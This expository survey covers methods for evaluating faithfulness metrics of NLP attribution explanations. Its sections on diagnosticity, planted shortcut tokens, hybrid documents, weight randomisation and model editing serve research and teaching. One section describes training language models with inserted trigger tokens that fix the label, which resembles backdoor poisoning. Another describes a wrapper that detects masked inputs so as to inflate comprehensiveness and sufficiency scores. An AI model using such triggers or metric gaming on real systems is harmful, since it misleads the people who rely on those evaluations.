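Two metrics can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Chan and colleagues trained a convolutional network to classify film reviews by sentiment, then used four attribution methods to explain its prediction for "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". Occlusion ranked first and LIME last on sufficiency, but they swapped places when the methods were ranked by the fraction of tokens needed to flip the decision.

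This can happen even when both metrics are right, because sufficiency keeps the top words and the other metric removes them. If a review contains several positive words, one may be enough to keep the prediction, but all of them may have to be removed to flip it. But a developer choosing between LIME and occlusion still needs to know which metric to trust, and nobody can look up the correct scores for a neural network.

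### Comparing attribution scores with random ones

Chan and colleagues propose to measure a metric's diagnosticity, which is how often it gives the better score to the more faithful of two explanations, u and v:

diagnosticity = P(the metric gives u the better score | u is more faithful than v)

Estimating this requires pairs in which one explanation is more faithful than the other. Chan and colleagues create v by giving each token a random number between 0 and 1, which cannot reflect anything the model did. They choose u at random from six sets of attribution scores: LIME, occlusion, and two versions each of gradients and integrated gradients, one using the mean and the other the L2 norm. They drew 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets and two models, BERT and a convolutional network. The table gives the averages over the datasets and the average number of model runs each metric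 needs per text.

| Metric | Diagnosticity, BERT | Diagnosticity, convolutional network | Runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5.0 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5.0 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87.1 |
| Fraction of tokens to flip | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39.4 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87.1 |
| Flip after removing the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1.0 |

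Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which have the highest diagnosticity and require little computation. Monotonicity does almost as well but needs one run per token, or about 193 runs for an average long film review.

The last row looks far worse than a coin toss because the study counts ties as failures. A pair counts as a success only if the attribution scores get a better result than the random ones. Removing a single token seldom flips the decision, so the two explanations usually tie at 0.

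*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) reports figures that show how much the treatment of ties matters. Zhou and Shah removed the top token from short film reviews and ran a RoBERTa model on the result. The decision flipped for 25.5% of reviews when LIME chose the token and for 3.4% when the scores were random. LIME can win a pair only if its token flips the decision, so the metric's diagnosticity for LIME cannot exceed 25.5%. But LIME loses at most 3.4% of the pairs, so it wins at least 88% of those that are not ties. If each tie counted as half a success, the diagnosticity would be 61%.

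More generally, if a share t of the pairs are ties and only strict wins count, a random metric will score (1 − t)/2. The flip metric is therefore nearly useless for judging the explanation of a single text, but its average over thousands of texts can distinguish a good method from random scores.

### Softer deletions

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat all the selected tokens alike, whatever their scores. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, replace whole-word deletion with a "soft" version that sets some of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero. Each number survives with probability q, which depends on the token's score a:

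q = a for soft sufficiency

q = 1 − a for soft comprehensiveness

For example, suppose a token has a score of 0.25 and an embedding of 768 numbers. The sufficiency test keeps about 192 of those numbers, and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 576. Both tests apply to every token, so nobody has to decide how many tokens belong to the explanation.

Zhao and Aletras also rescale both metrics by the difference between the model's probabilities for the full text and for an all-zero input. If the probability is 0.95 for the full text, 0.50 for the all-zero input and 0.86 after the soft sufficiency test, the normalized score is (0.86 − 0.50)/(0.95 − 0.50) = 0.8. Higher normalized scores are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

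They measured diagnosticity on four datasets with BERT-family models and five attribution methods, namely input times gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two methods based on attention.

| Metric | Ordinary | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| Normalized comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Normalized sufficiency | 0.349 | 0.462 |

The soft versions did better on average, though soft comprehensiveness did slightly worse on MultiRC and soft sufficiency did worse on AG-News. The ordinary metrics did much worse than in the study by Chan and colleagues. With BERT on short film reviews, for example, comprehensiveness had a diagnosticity of 0.754 in that study and 0.409 in Zhao and Aletras's. Part of the gap may be due to different attribution methods, since Zhao and Aletras did not include LIME or occlusion.

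Three of the four numbers in the table are below 0.5, but they may not be worse than chance. Zhao and Aletras use the same formula as Chan and colleagues, which does not count a tie as a success, and their metrics can create ties. They set comprehensiveness to 0 if removing words raises the probability, and they limit sufficiency in a similar way. Two explanations that both raise the probability can therefore get identical scores. If a fifth of the pairs were ties, guessing would give 0.40, and 0.394 would be about as good as chance. Without the share of ties, we cannot tell whether any of these metrics beats guessing, and some of the difference between soft and ordinary metrics could come from different numbers of ties.

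Another problem with the soft metrics is that their formulas reward high scores on every token. If a heatmap gives every token a score of 1, soft sufficiency keeps the whole text and soft comprehensiveness removes all of it, so the heatmap gets a perfect 1 on both without showing which words matter. Random scores average 0.5 and erase about half of each text, so a method could beat them just by giving high scores to everything. In one of Zhao and Aletras's examples, integrated gradients gave nearly even scores to the words of a news article and got 0.997 for soft comprehensiveness and 0.962 for soft sufficiency, while random scores got 0.003 and 0.315. Zhao and Aletras see such cases as an advantage of the soft metrics, because the model may really have weighed all the words equally, but uniformly high scores would produce the same result even if it hadn't. Fixing the total share of numbers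 kept would stop methods from gaining by scoring every token highly.

### What diagnosticity assumes

Measuring diagnosticity requires assuming that attribution scores are more faithful than random ones. This is plausible on average, because attribution methods, unlike random scoring, use the model. But testing this assumption is part of the purpose of faithfulness metrics.

Chan and colleagues allow for pairs in which the attribution scores are not more faithful than the random ones. They prove that if the probability of such a pair is ε, the estimate of diagnosticity is off by at most ε. They presume that ε is small but do not measure it. A perfect metric would favour the attribution scores only when they were more faithful, so its estimated diagnosticity would be 1 − ε. The 76.7% for comprehensiveness on BERT could therefore come from an imperfect metric tested on pairs in which the attribution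 scores were always more faithful, or from a perfect metric if they were no more faithful than random ones for 23.3% of texts. Basu and Chakraborty give some reason to worry about the second possibility, since they found that explanations often did worse than random words, although they too relied on a deletion test.

The choice of attribution methods can also favour a metric. Occlusion always gets a perfect faithfulness correlation if it removes words in the same way as the metric, because its scores are the same drops in output that the metric measures. Occlusion supplies about a sixth of Chan and colleagues' pairs, so these alone would add almost 17 points to the metric's diagnosticity. The other five sets of scores would then average about 60% on BERT, compared with 66.9% overall.

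Finally, distinguishing attribution scores from random numbers is easy, but a developer usually needs to compare two serious methods. A metric could do well on the first task and still fail to show whether LIME or occlusion was better for the review of the cop story.

### Planting a shortcut

One way out of the circle is to train a model so that researchers know which words it uses. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, add artificial words to a dataset so that they determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

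- With a single token, the word "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- With a token in context, "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another special word is also present.
- With an ordered pair, both "#0" and "#1" are present and the first of them gives the label.

They took random texts from the original data, inserted the shortcut at random positions and set the label to match. Adding these texts made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-word shortcuts, they also inserted just one of the words into some ordinary texts without changing the label, so that the model could not use that word alone to predict the label.

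Before testing any explanations, they checked that the models had learned the shortcuts. On test texts that all contained a shortcut, the models were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time on the same texts, the rate expected from guessing, so nothing else in those texts revealed the label. On ordinary texts, learning the shortcut lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points on average.

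A faithful method should therefore rank the shortcut highest. Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of shortcut words among the top one or two tokens. The table shows the results on SST-2 for BERT and an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. The baseline for integrated gradients consisted of mask tokens for BERT and unknown-word tokens for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 variants of each text.

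| Method | BERT, single token | BERT, in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, single token | LSTM, in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input times gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
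| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The best method depends on the model. The gradient norm finds the planted shortcut almost every time in BERT, but in the LSTM it typically finds only one word of a two-word shortcut. Input times gradient does well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Taking the mean of the gradients instead of the norm gives much worse results on BERT. A method that finds a single planted word may miss a pair, so passing the easiest test is weak evidence that a method will pass harder ones.

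Precision doesn't always show when one word of a pair is ranked too low. On a dataset of toxic comments with an ordered pair of words, the LSTM's gradients had a precision of 0.56 with the norm and 0.60 with the mean. But finding both words required going 13 tokens down the ranking with the norm and 21 with the mean.

The shortcut gives the right answer only for texts in which one or two artificial words completely determine the label. The evidence in a natural review is often spread over many words, and a method that is good at finding the artificial words may be bad at dividing credit among ten mildly positive adjectives. The test also doesn't take into account the size of the scores or the order of all the other words. Bastings and colleagues add that they trained each model once and studied only English texts with two classes, and that other shortcuts might give other results.

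Planted words can also test a metric, because a metric that works should favour the methods that find them. Zhou and Shah tested attribution methods on short film reviews using both planted words and comprehensiveness, and the two tests ranked the methods differently. For the first test, they gave the reviews random labels and added a sentence that revealed the label, such as "I like this movie" or "A total waste of time". On average, all the words of the added sentence fell within the top 37% of the gradient norm's ranking, compared with 60% for LIME and 83% for SHAP. On the original reviews, however, the gradient norm had the lowest comprehensiveness of five methods, at 0.327, and LIME had the highest, at 0.682. The two tests used different models, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they mean that a method's comprehensiveness on ordinary text is a poor guide to whether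 it will find a planted sentence.

### Splicing documents together

Planting words requires a new model. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) instead build new texts for an existing model. They shuffle the sentences of a test set, join ten at a time into a "hybrid" document and let the model classify it. If the model assigns a hybrid newsgroup post to electronics, the explanation scores a hit when its highest-scoring word comes from a post about electronics. Every sentence stays intact, so the inputs are less damaged than in a deletion test, though the document as a whole makes no sense.

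They also tested explanations on grammar. A model read the start of a sentence, such as "the link provided by the editor above", and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. The subject, "link", should get the highest score. The table gives the share of hits for an LSTM, and for the grammar test it counts only cases where the model predicted correctly. LIMSSE is a version of LIME, proposed in the same paper, that runs the model on short pieces of the text. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and divides it among the inputs layer by layer.

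| Highest-scored word chosen by | Restaurant and business reviews | Newsgroup posts | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Random choice | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Always the word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

The random row shows how far above chance a method can score on each test. On reviews, a random word gets a hit 70% of the time, because there are only two classes and most of the sentences usually belong to the predicted one. The gradient norm does slightly worse, probably because it ignores whether a word counts for or against the class. This is a reason for caution about diagnosticity, which would treat the gradient norm as more faithful than random scores for the same network.

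The two tests also disagree about the best method. LIMSSE scores highest on hybrid documents, but on the grammar test it is barely better than always choosing the word before the verb. It uses pieces of text at most six words long, so it cannot detect that a verb depends on a subject further away. Poerner and colleagues would have recommended a different method if they had used only one of the tests.

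Poerner and colleagues also acknowledge that their correct answers are only approximate. A positive review can contain negative or neutral sentences, and the subject is not always the only clue to whether the verb is singular or plural. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" also suggests a plural verb, but it does not count as a hit. They therefore trust comparisons between methods more than the absolute numbers. The hit rate also covers only the top-ranked word, so a method could score perfectly with the other words in any order.

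### Randomising the model's weights

Another check does not require a known correct explanation. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) points out that a model's weights encode what it has learned, so an explanation that helps to debug the model has to depend on them. The check replaces trained weights with random ones and compares the explanations before and after. It can randomize all the weights at once, add one layer after another, or randomize a single layer while leaving the others intact. If the explanations barely change, the method is not explaining the trained model. A second version compares the explanations of a model trained on shuffled labels with those of a model trained on the correct labels.

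The checks were developed on images, and several popular methods failed them. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the methods fully passed. A map of a handwritten zero, for example, often looked much the same whether the model was trained on correct or random labels. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some failed methods, such as guided backpropagation, had done very well on other metrics. This is evidence against those metrics, because they gave high scores to explanations that depended little on the model.

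However, passing the check is not evidence of faithfulness. Suppose a method explains the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ by giving the first word the score w₂ and the second word the score w₁. The method passes because its scores change whenever the weights change, but it gives each word the other word's weight.

Failing is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the task and the data. If a picture contains only one object, a trained model and a random one may both produce maps that outline it. The paper's experiment used images with several objects and a model trained to classify only one of them. Guided backpropagation then passed, because it highlighted the right object for the trained model and gave visibly different maps for the random one. The outcome also depends on how similarity is measured, since some measures showed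 a clear change where the maps looked nearly identical. A text with one obviously emotional word could cause the same problem as a picture with one object, but this evidence comes entirely from images.

### Editing what a model knows

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) test metrics for explanations that a model writes in prose. Their test does not rely on the assumption that attribution methods beat random scores, which would make no sense for prose explanations. They edit one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that fits one copy is unfaithful to the other. A metric succeeds if it gives the matching explanation a strictly higher score.

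Zaman and Srivastava tested seven metrics on four tasks and two models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters. No metric scored significantly above 0.50 in all eight combinations of task and model. The most reliable one, which paraphrases the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same, scored above 0.50 in all eight, but significantly so in only five.

Ties again distort the results for a metric that replaces the reasoning with filler and checks whether the answer changes. Zaman and Srivastava found that its diagnosticity on factual questions was 0.008 with this yes-or-no check and 0.824 when they measured the change in the answer's probability instead. The graded version is more useful for a single explanation, but the score of 0.008 almost certainly reflects ties, not a tendency to score unfaithful explanations higher.

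The method depends on the edits working. An explanation that matches a model's edited facts should be more predictable to that model than one that does not, but on a task about capital cities this was true less than half the time. Low scores on that task may therefore be due to the edits. The same idea could in principle test token scores if researchers could make two models give the same answer because of different words.

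### Searching for the best score

The attribution methods so far compute their scores without using the metric that then evaluates them. One can also search for the explanation that scores highest on the metric. Hase and colleagues tried several searches, the simplest of which draws random sets of words, measures the sufficiency of each and keeps the best. This is very different from assigning random scores, because the search runs the model on every set. Both the search and LIME could run the model about 1,000 times per text.

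Random search scored better than LIME on sufficiency, where lower is better, in nine of ten comparisons across five datasets and models trained with and without masked copies. On SNLI with ordinary training, random search scored −1.54 points and LIME scored 20.00. Some of the other differences were tiny, such as −5.97 against −5.90 on MultiRC. On comprehensiveness, LIME scored better in seven of the ten comparisons.

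A better search starts from ten random sets of words and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that improve the metric. On BoolQ with ordinary training, it reached a comprehensiveness of 72.78, compared with 55.78 for random search and 52.02 for LIME. Both searches have an advantage over LIME because they can choose a new set of words for each length. LIME has to use one ranking, so its top 10% of words always includes its top 5%.

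Zhou and Shah searched for a complete ranking instead, using the kind of beam search that Edin and colleagues later used to find the limits of AOPC. They optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency on short film reviews. The first three columns below show this difference and its two parts, and the others show metrics that the search did not optimise.

| Scores | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Flip after removing the top token | Fraction of tokens to flip |
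|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 26.4% | 40.6% |
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% |

The search took 4.37 seconds per text, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. A search that kept only the most promising ranking took 0.38 seconds and still beat LIME on the target.

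Another metric failed outright. It adds words in order from the lowest score to the highest and measures how steadily the output rises, using only ranks. Random scores did best, with 0.599, compared with 0.423 for the beam search and 0.342 for LIME. This is probably because a good ranking adds the important words last, so the output moves up and down almost at random for most of the test. Zhou and Shah conclude that the metric is fundamentally flawed. However, it closely resembles monotonicity, which had high diagnosticity in the study by Chan and colleagues, so a small change to a formula can determine whether a metric works.

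### Raising the score without improving the explanation

A metric can also improve because somebody changes the model. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploit the fact that a text with missing words is easy to recognise. The title refers to the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Their procedure wraps an ordinary classifier in a second model, the detector, which sorts each input into one of three cases:

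1. If the text is complete, the original classifier handles it as usual.
2. If only the explanation is left, the wrapper returns a probability of 1 for the original class, which gives the best possible sufficiency.
3. If the explanation is missing, the wrapper returns 0 for that class, which gives the best possible comprehensiveness.

Suppose a classifier gives a review a 0.7 probability of being positive, and 0.4 after the top words are removed. Comprehensiveness is the difference, 0.3. With the wrapper, the second probability falls to 0 and comprehensiveness rises to 0.7, the maximum for this review, although the prediction and heatmap for the complete text don't change.

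The table shows comprehensiveness before and after wrapping, with the top 10% of tokens as the explanation. Accuracy on complete texts did not change.

| Scores | Film reviews, original | Film reviews, wrapped | BoolQ, original | BoolQ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.73 |
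| Random | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 0.65 |

Random explanations scored higher with the wrapper than LIME did without it. Sufficiency rose less, by 0.05 on average for film reviews, because the original classifier was already 85.8% confident when given only the explanation.

This result matters most when researchers compare models, or train a model and its explanations together to get a high score. It does not affect a comparison of LIME and occlusion on one fixed model that has no wrapper. Nobody would build this wrapper by accident, but training that rewards comprehensiveness could teach a model similar behavior, since treating damaged texts differently may be the easiest way to get a high score.

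Scoring explanations with a separate model does not solve the problem either. EVAL-X, another set of metrics, scores an explanation by whether a second model, trained on randomly masked texts, can recover the label from it. Hsia and colleagues show that an explanation can get the best possible score by encoding the predicted label in its choice of tokens, even if those tokens did not affect the decision.

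### Is the best-scoring explanation the most faithful?

Zhou and Shah argue for using the search because researchers who accept comprehensiveness and sufficiency as measures of quality have no obvious reason to prefer an explanation that scores worse. The usual worry is that the search exploits accidents, such as a word that matters only in one oddly damaged version of the text. To check this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings. On comprehensiveness and the fraction of tokens to flip, the search's scores got worse slightly faster than the other methods' scores, but they were still the best even after many words had changed places. Its good results on the fraction of tokens to flip also suggest that it was not just exploiting a quirk of one formula.

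Hase and colleagues accept optimisation too, but only for models trained on masked copies. With an ordinary model, a search can find leftover words on which the model happens to be very confident. For example, it might return "did", the word left when Feng and colleagues cut down the question about Tesla, as the ideal explanation.

The planted words give the most direct evidence, and it is mixed. When Zhou and Shah added a single revealing word, the beam search always ranked it first, but so did LIME and occlusion. When they added a sentence to the reviews of only one class, the search had the highest precision, 0.92 compared with 0.84 for LIME. When they added sentences to both classes, its precision fell to 0.67, behind LIME and occlusion at 0.72. The search was also behind SHAP when the label determined small words throughout the text, such as "a" or "the". Zhou and Shah suggest that deleting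 words imitates the difference between a text with the evidence and a text without it, but does not turn a text into an example of the other class.

So the highest-scoring explanation did not always best identify the words the model used. It shows only which words change the output most when they are removed or kept in a particular way. Searching for the highest-scoring explanation makes sense for a developer who wants to know exactly that and whose model can handle missing words. But the search only ranks the words, so it cannot show how much more the first word matters than the second.

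Zhou and Shah also point out that for any attribution method, one can define a metric on which it comes first, by measuring how far other methods' scores are from its own. Coming first therefore means little without an independent reason to trust the metric. They would prefer to test whether an explanation measurably helps people, for example to find a false correlation before a model goes into use. This would be valuable, but it would not settle whether the explanation is faithful, since people can also benefit from heatmaps that are wrong about the model, as in the example by Jacovi and Goldberg.

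## What does confidence mean for an explanation, and how is it measured?

A heatmap can mark the right words without showing how confident the model was in its prediction. Readers might expect strong shading when the model is 99% confident and weak shading when it is close to guessing. Whether a heatmap's scores reflect confidence is a separate question from whether they are faithful. Papers on explanations use "confidence" and "uncertainty" in three senses. Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.69 probability of being positive.

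- Model confidence is the 0.69 itself, and confidence indication is how well one could work out that number from the attribution scores alone.
- Attribution uncertainty concerns the scores. If LIME gives "great" a score of 0.30 on one run and 0.41 on the next, the score is uncertain, although the model's output is 0.69 both times.
- Some words lower the model's confidence. If the model would give the review 0.93 without the words "dreadful" and "hard", those words help to explain why it was only 69% sure.

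A model's confidence in its prediction can vary separately from the uncertainty of the attribution scores. Sampled scores may change from run to run even when the model is 99% confident, and exact Shapley values stay the same across runs even when the prediction is nearly 50/50. *Calibrated Explanations* (2023) describes score uncertainty as a mostly unaddressed problem.

Confidence also differs from correctness. A model is calibrated if it is right about 69% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.69. Many neural networks are right less often than their probabilities suggest.

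### Predicting the model's confidence from the scores

*Properties of Explanations*, a book chapter based on a 2018 list by Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, includes a property called certainty, which is whether an explanation reflects how certain the model is. The chapter warns that it is unclear how to measure every property on the list, but Atanasova and colleagues proposed a way to measure certainty for text classifiers.

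Their method needs a score for every token and every class. They reason that when a model recognises a strong pattern for one class, the tokens in that pattern should get high scores for that class and strongly negative scores for the others. When the model is unsure, it has presumably found no strong pattern, so no token should score high for any class. With two classes, they measure the difference as

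distance = Σⱼ (score of token j for the predicted class − score of token j for the other class)

Suppose the scores are complete, meaning they add up to the change from the baseline output, and the model gives each class a probability of 0.5 on the baseline. If the model predicts "positive" at 0.9, the scores for "positive" add up to 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and the scores for "negative" add up to 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the distance is 0.8. If the model predicts "positive" at 0.6, the sums are 0.1 and −0.1, and the distance is 0.2.

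Strong scores can also produce a distance of 0.2. If "superb" scores 0.4 for "positive" and "dreadful" scores −0.3, they also add up to 0.1. The reasoning above leaves out this case, in which the model is unsure because it found two strong, opposing patterns. The distance is still correct because the two scores partly cancel, but a reader who judges confidence by the darkness of the shading would overestimate the model's confidence.

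With more than two classes, each token has several differences. Atanasova and colleagues take the maximum, minimum and mean of each token's differences, then add up each of these three values over all tokens. The table shows invented scores for a sentence pair that the model classifies as a contradiction. Tokens not in the table score 0.

| Token | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment | Maximum difference | Minimum difference | Mean difference |
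|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "empty-handed" | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| "walking" | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Sum | 0.35 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.525 |

A logistic regression then predicts the model's confidence from these three sums, or from the single distance if there are two classes. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds a constant and converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. Atanasova and colleagues fit it on five different splits of the data and measure the mean absolute error on the test part of each:

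MAE = 1/N · Σ | confidence − predicted confidence |

If the model's confidence on three texts is 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and the regression predicts 0.90, 0.92 and 0.75, the absolute errors are 0.05, 0.02 and 0.15. Their mean, the MAE, is 0.073. A lower MAE means the predictions are closer to the model's confidence.

### Why rare cases get extra weight

A low error can be misleading if the model is almost always confident. Suppose 95 out of 100 predictions have a confidence of 0.98 and the other five have 0.60. A regression that ignores the scores and always predicts the average, 0.961, has an MAE of only 0.036. Atanasova and colleagues found that the regression began to predict only the average confidence for some of their models, including BERT.

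They therefore also report a version with up-sampling. They divide the confidence range into ten intervals, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1.0, and randomly duplicate training examples in the less common intervals until each has as many as the largest. In the example, both groups would then have 95 training cases, and the average confidence would be 0.79. Always predicting 0.79 gives an MAE of 0.19, so a regression can no longer do well without information from the scores. Up-sampling had a similar effect on real data, raising the MAE for random attribution scores on e-SNLI from 0.087 to 0.276.

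Up-sampling duplicates texts without adding new information. If only three texts have a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, each may be repeated thousands of times, and the regression may fit their peculiarities. Up-sampling also cannot fill every interval. The predicted class has the highest probability, so its confidence is never below 0.5 with two classes or 0.33 with three.

### When complete scores reveal confidence

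Completeness can provide this property by construction. In a two-class model with a neutral baseline, the scores for the two classes always have opposite sums, so

confidence = 0.5 + distance / 2

and a distance of 0.8 can only mean a confidence of 0.9. With three classes, the mean difference does the same job. In the contradiction example, the scores for the predicted class add up to 0.35, and a neutral baseline gives that class 1/3, so the model's confidence is 0.683. The sum of the mean differences, 0.525, is exactly 1.5 times 0.35.

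Logistic regression cannot fit the two-class relationship perfectly, because the relationship is a straight line and the regression produces a curve. A curve that is correct at 0.5 and 0.9 predicts 0.75 when the true confidence is 0.7. The fit is exact if the scores explain the logits instead of the probabilities. The distance for a prediction at 0.9 is then ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2, which the logistic function converts back to 0.9.

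Completeness does not specify how the total is divided among the tokens. A method that gave each of the n tokens in a review the same score, (confidence − 0.5)/n, would reveal the confidence perfectly, but its heatmap would show every token in the same colour. A good result on confidence indication is therefore not evidence of faithfulness.

In practice, the scores may not match the confidence for several reasons, one of which is approximation error. Sundararajan and colleagues report that their approximation of integrated gradients usually comes within 5% of the exact integral, and they recommend checking the sum and adding steps if it is off. A 5% shortfall would reduce the distance of 0.8 to 0.76, making the confidence appear to be 0.88. Sampled Shapley values can be further off if each token has its own random orders. If each of 20 scores has an independent error with a standard deviation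 of 0.02, the error in their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.09. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values with a weighted regression like LIME's, avoids this problem. Sarpong and Commey explain that it forces the scores to add up to the right total, though each score is still an estimate.

The baseline matters more. If a model gives the baseline a 0.7 probability of being positive, a positive prediction at 0.9 has a distance of 2 × (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.4, while a negative prediction at 0.9 has a distance of 2 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 1.2. One regression on the distance cannot assign the same confidence to both. The baseline can also vary between texts, for example if it consists of mask tokens and the model's output differs between 20 masks and 500. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with an output near zero, but the two probabilities in a two-class model add up to 1, so they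 cannot both be near zero. The best available choice is a baseline with both outputs near 0.5.

Taking the L2 norm can remove the information. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the gradient for "negative" is the gradient for "positive" with every sign reversed. The norm discards signs, so each token gets the same score for both classes, and the distance is 0 at any level of confidence. Atanasova and colleagues' results for a convolutional network on film reviews fit this explanation. With up-sampling, the error of input times gradient was 0.071 with the mean and 0.160 with the norm, which was no better than random scores.

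### Training a model to show its confidence

A developer can also train a model so that its explanations indicate its confidence. *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) does this for explanations made of whole sentences. Its BERT model reads a document, usually with a claim or question about it, then predicts a label and gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1. Sentences that score at least 0.5 form the explanation. The model learns from correct labels and from sentences that people marked as evidence, so it outputs the scores itself instead of relying on an attribution method to compute them afterwards.

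To add confidence indication, they take the maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation of the sentence scores. A linear layer, which computes a weighted sum, predicts the model's confidence p from these four numbers. The training then tries to minimise

loss = | p − p̂ |

where p̂ is the prediction, along with the usual losses for the labels and the sentences. They chose the absolute error over the squared error so that a few outliers, such as sentences that strongly support the opposite class, would not have too much influence.

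The table compares ordinary training with training that includes this loss. The gap is the average difference between the model's confidence in its label and its score for the top sentence. Sentence F1 measures agreement with the sentences that people marked.

| Dataset | Gap, ordinary | Gap, with the loss | Sentence F1, ordinary | Sentence F1, with the loss | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with the loss |
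|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 0.10 | 0.05 | 93.9 | 93.8 | 89.4 | 87.9 |
| MultiRC | 0.05 | 0.04 | 78.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Film reviews | 0.12 | 0.05 | 73.8 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 89.9 |

The gap shrank on all three datasets, but the training rewarded something close to this. Agreement with people barely changed, and Atanasova and colleagues suspect that confidence indication is less related to such agreement than the other properties they trained for. Accuracy rose by 2.5 points on film reviews and fell by 1.5 on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against documents. The gain may be less impressive than it looks, because the film-review test set in their 2020 study had 199 reviews, and 2.5 points on a set of that size is five reviews.

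The loss can also shrink without the explanation improving, because training can adjust the model's confidence to match the sentence scores. In one of the paper's examples, both versions of the model selected the same sentence, which praised a film's "astonishing special effects". The ordinary model labelled the review negative with a probability of 0.99, and the new one labelled it positive, also with 0.99. The new label was correct, but the loss does not depend on whether labels are correct. A model that gave 0.99 to every label it chose and to every top sentence could have almost no loss and still be wrong half the time.

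There is some evidence that the loss made models rely more on the documents. On MultiRC, models given only the question and answer were 63.5% accurate after ordinary training and 60.1% accurate after training with the loss. Accuracy on complete inputs was almost the same for both kinds of training. On FEVER, the loss reduced accuracy on partial inputs by 2.0 points, but it reduced accuracy on complete inputs by nearly as much.

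Confidence indication does not replace human annotation. Without any marked sentences in training, adding the loss raised sentence F1 from 50.0 to 60.0 on film reviews and from 56.1 to 57.5 on FEVER, but lowered it from 34.8 to 25.4 on MultiRC. All of these scores are far below those obtained with annotation.

### Words that lower confidence

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Looking Back at Model Explanations* (Chen, Du and Ji, 2022) explains a model's low confidence using the words ranked lowest in an explanation, which most heatmap readers ignore. In the paper's example, a model correctly classifies a review as positive with 69% confidence. The lowest-scored words are "dreadful" and "hard", and removing both raises the confidence to 93%. The paper calls such words "uncertain words".

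They first calibrate each model by temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a positive constant so that the probabilities better match how often the model is right. They then use two attribution methods, occlusion and Shapley values estimated from 200 samples per word. A negative occlusion score means that the model becomes more confident when the word is removed. With two classes, temperature scaling changes the size of an occlusion score but not its sign, because dividing the logits by a positive constant cannot reverse which of two texts gets the higher probability.

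Chen and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, toxic comments and tweets by US senators, with 1,000 texts from each dataset. Removing the ten lowest-scored words from a film review, or the five lowest from the shorter texts, raised the models' confidence, and choosing the words by Shapley values generally raised it more than choosing them by occlusion. The increase partly follows from the definition of occlusion scores, since a word's score is negative only if removing that word raises the confidence. The experiment shows that confidence also rises when several words are removed at once.

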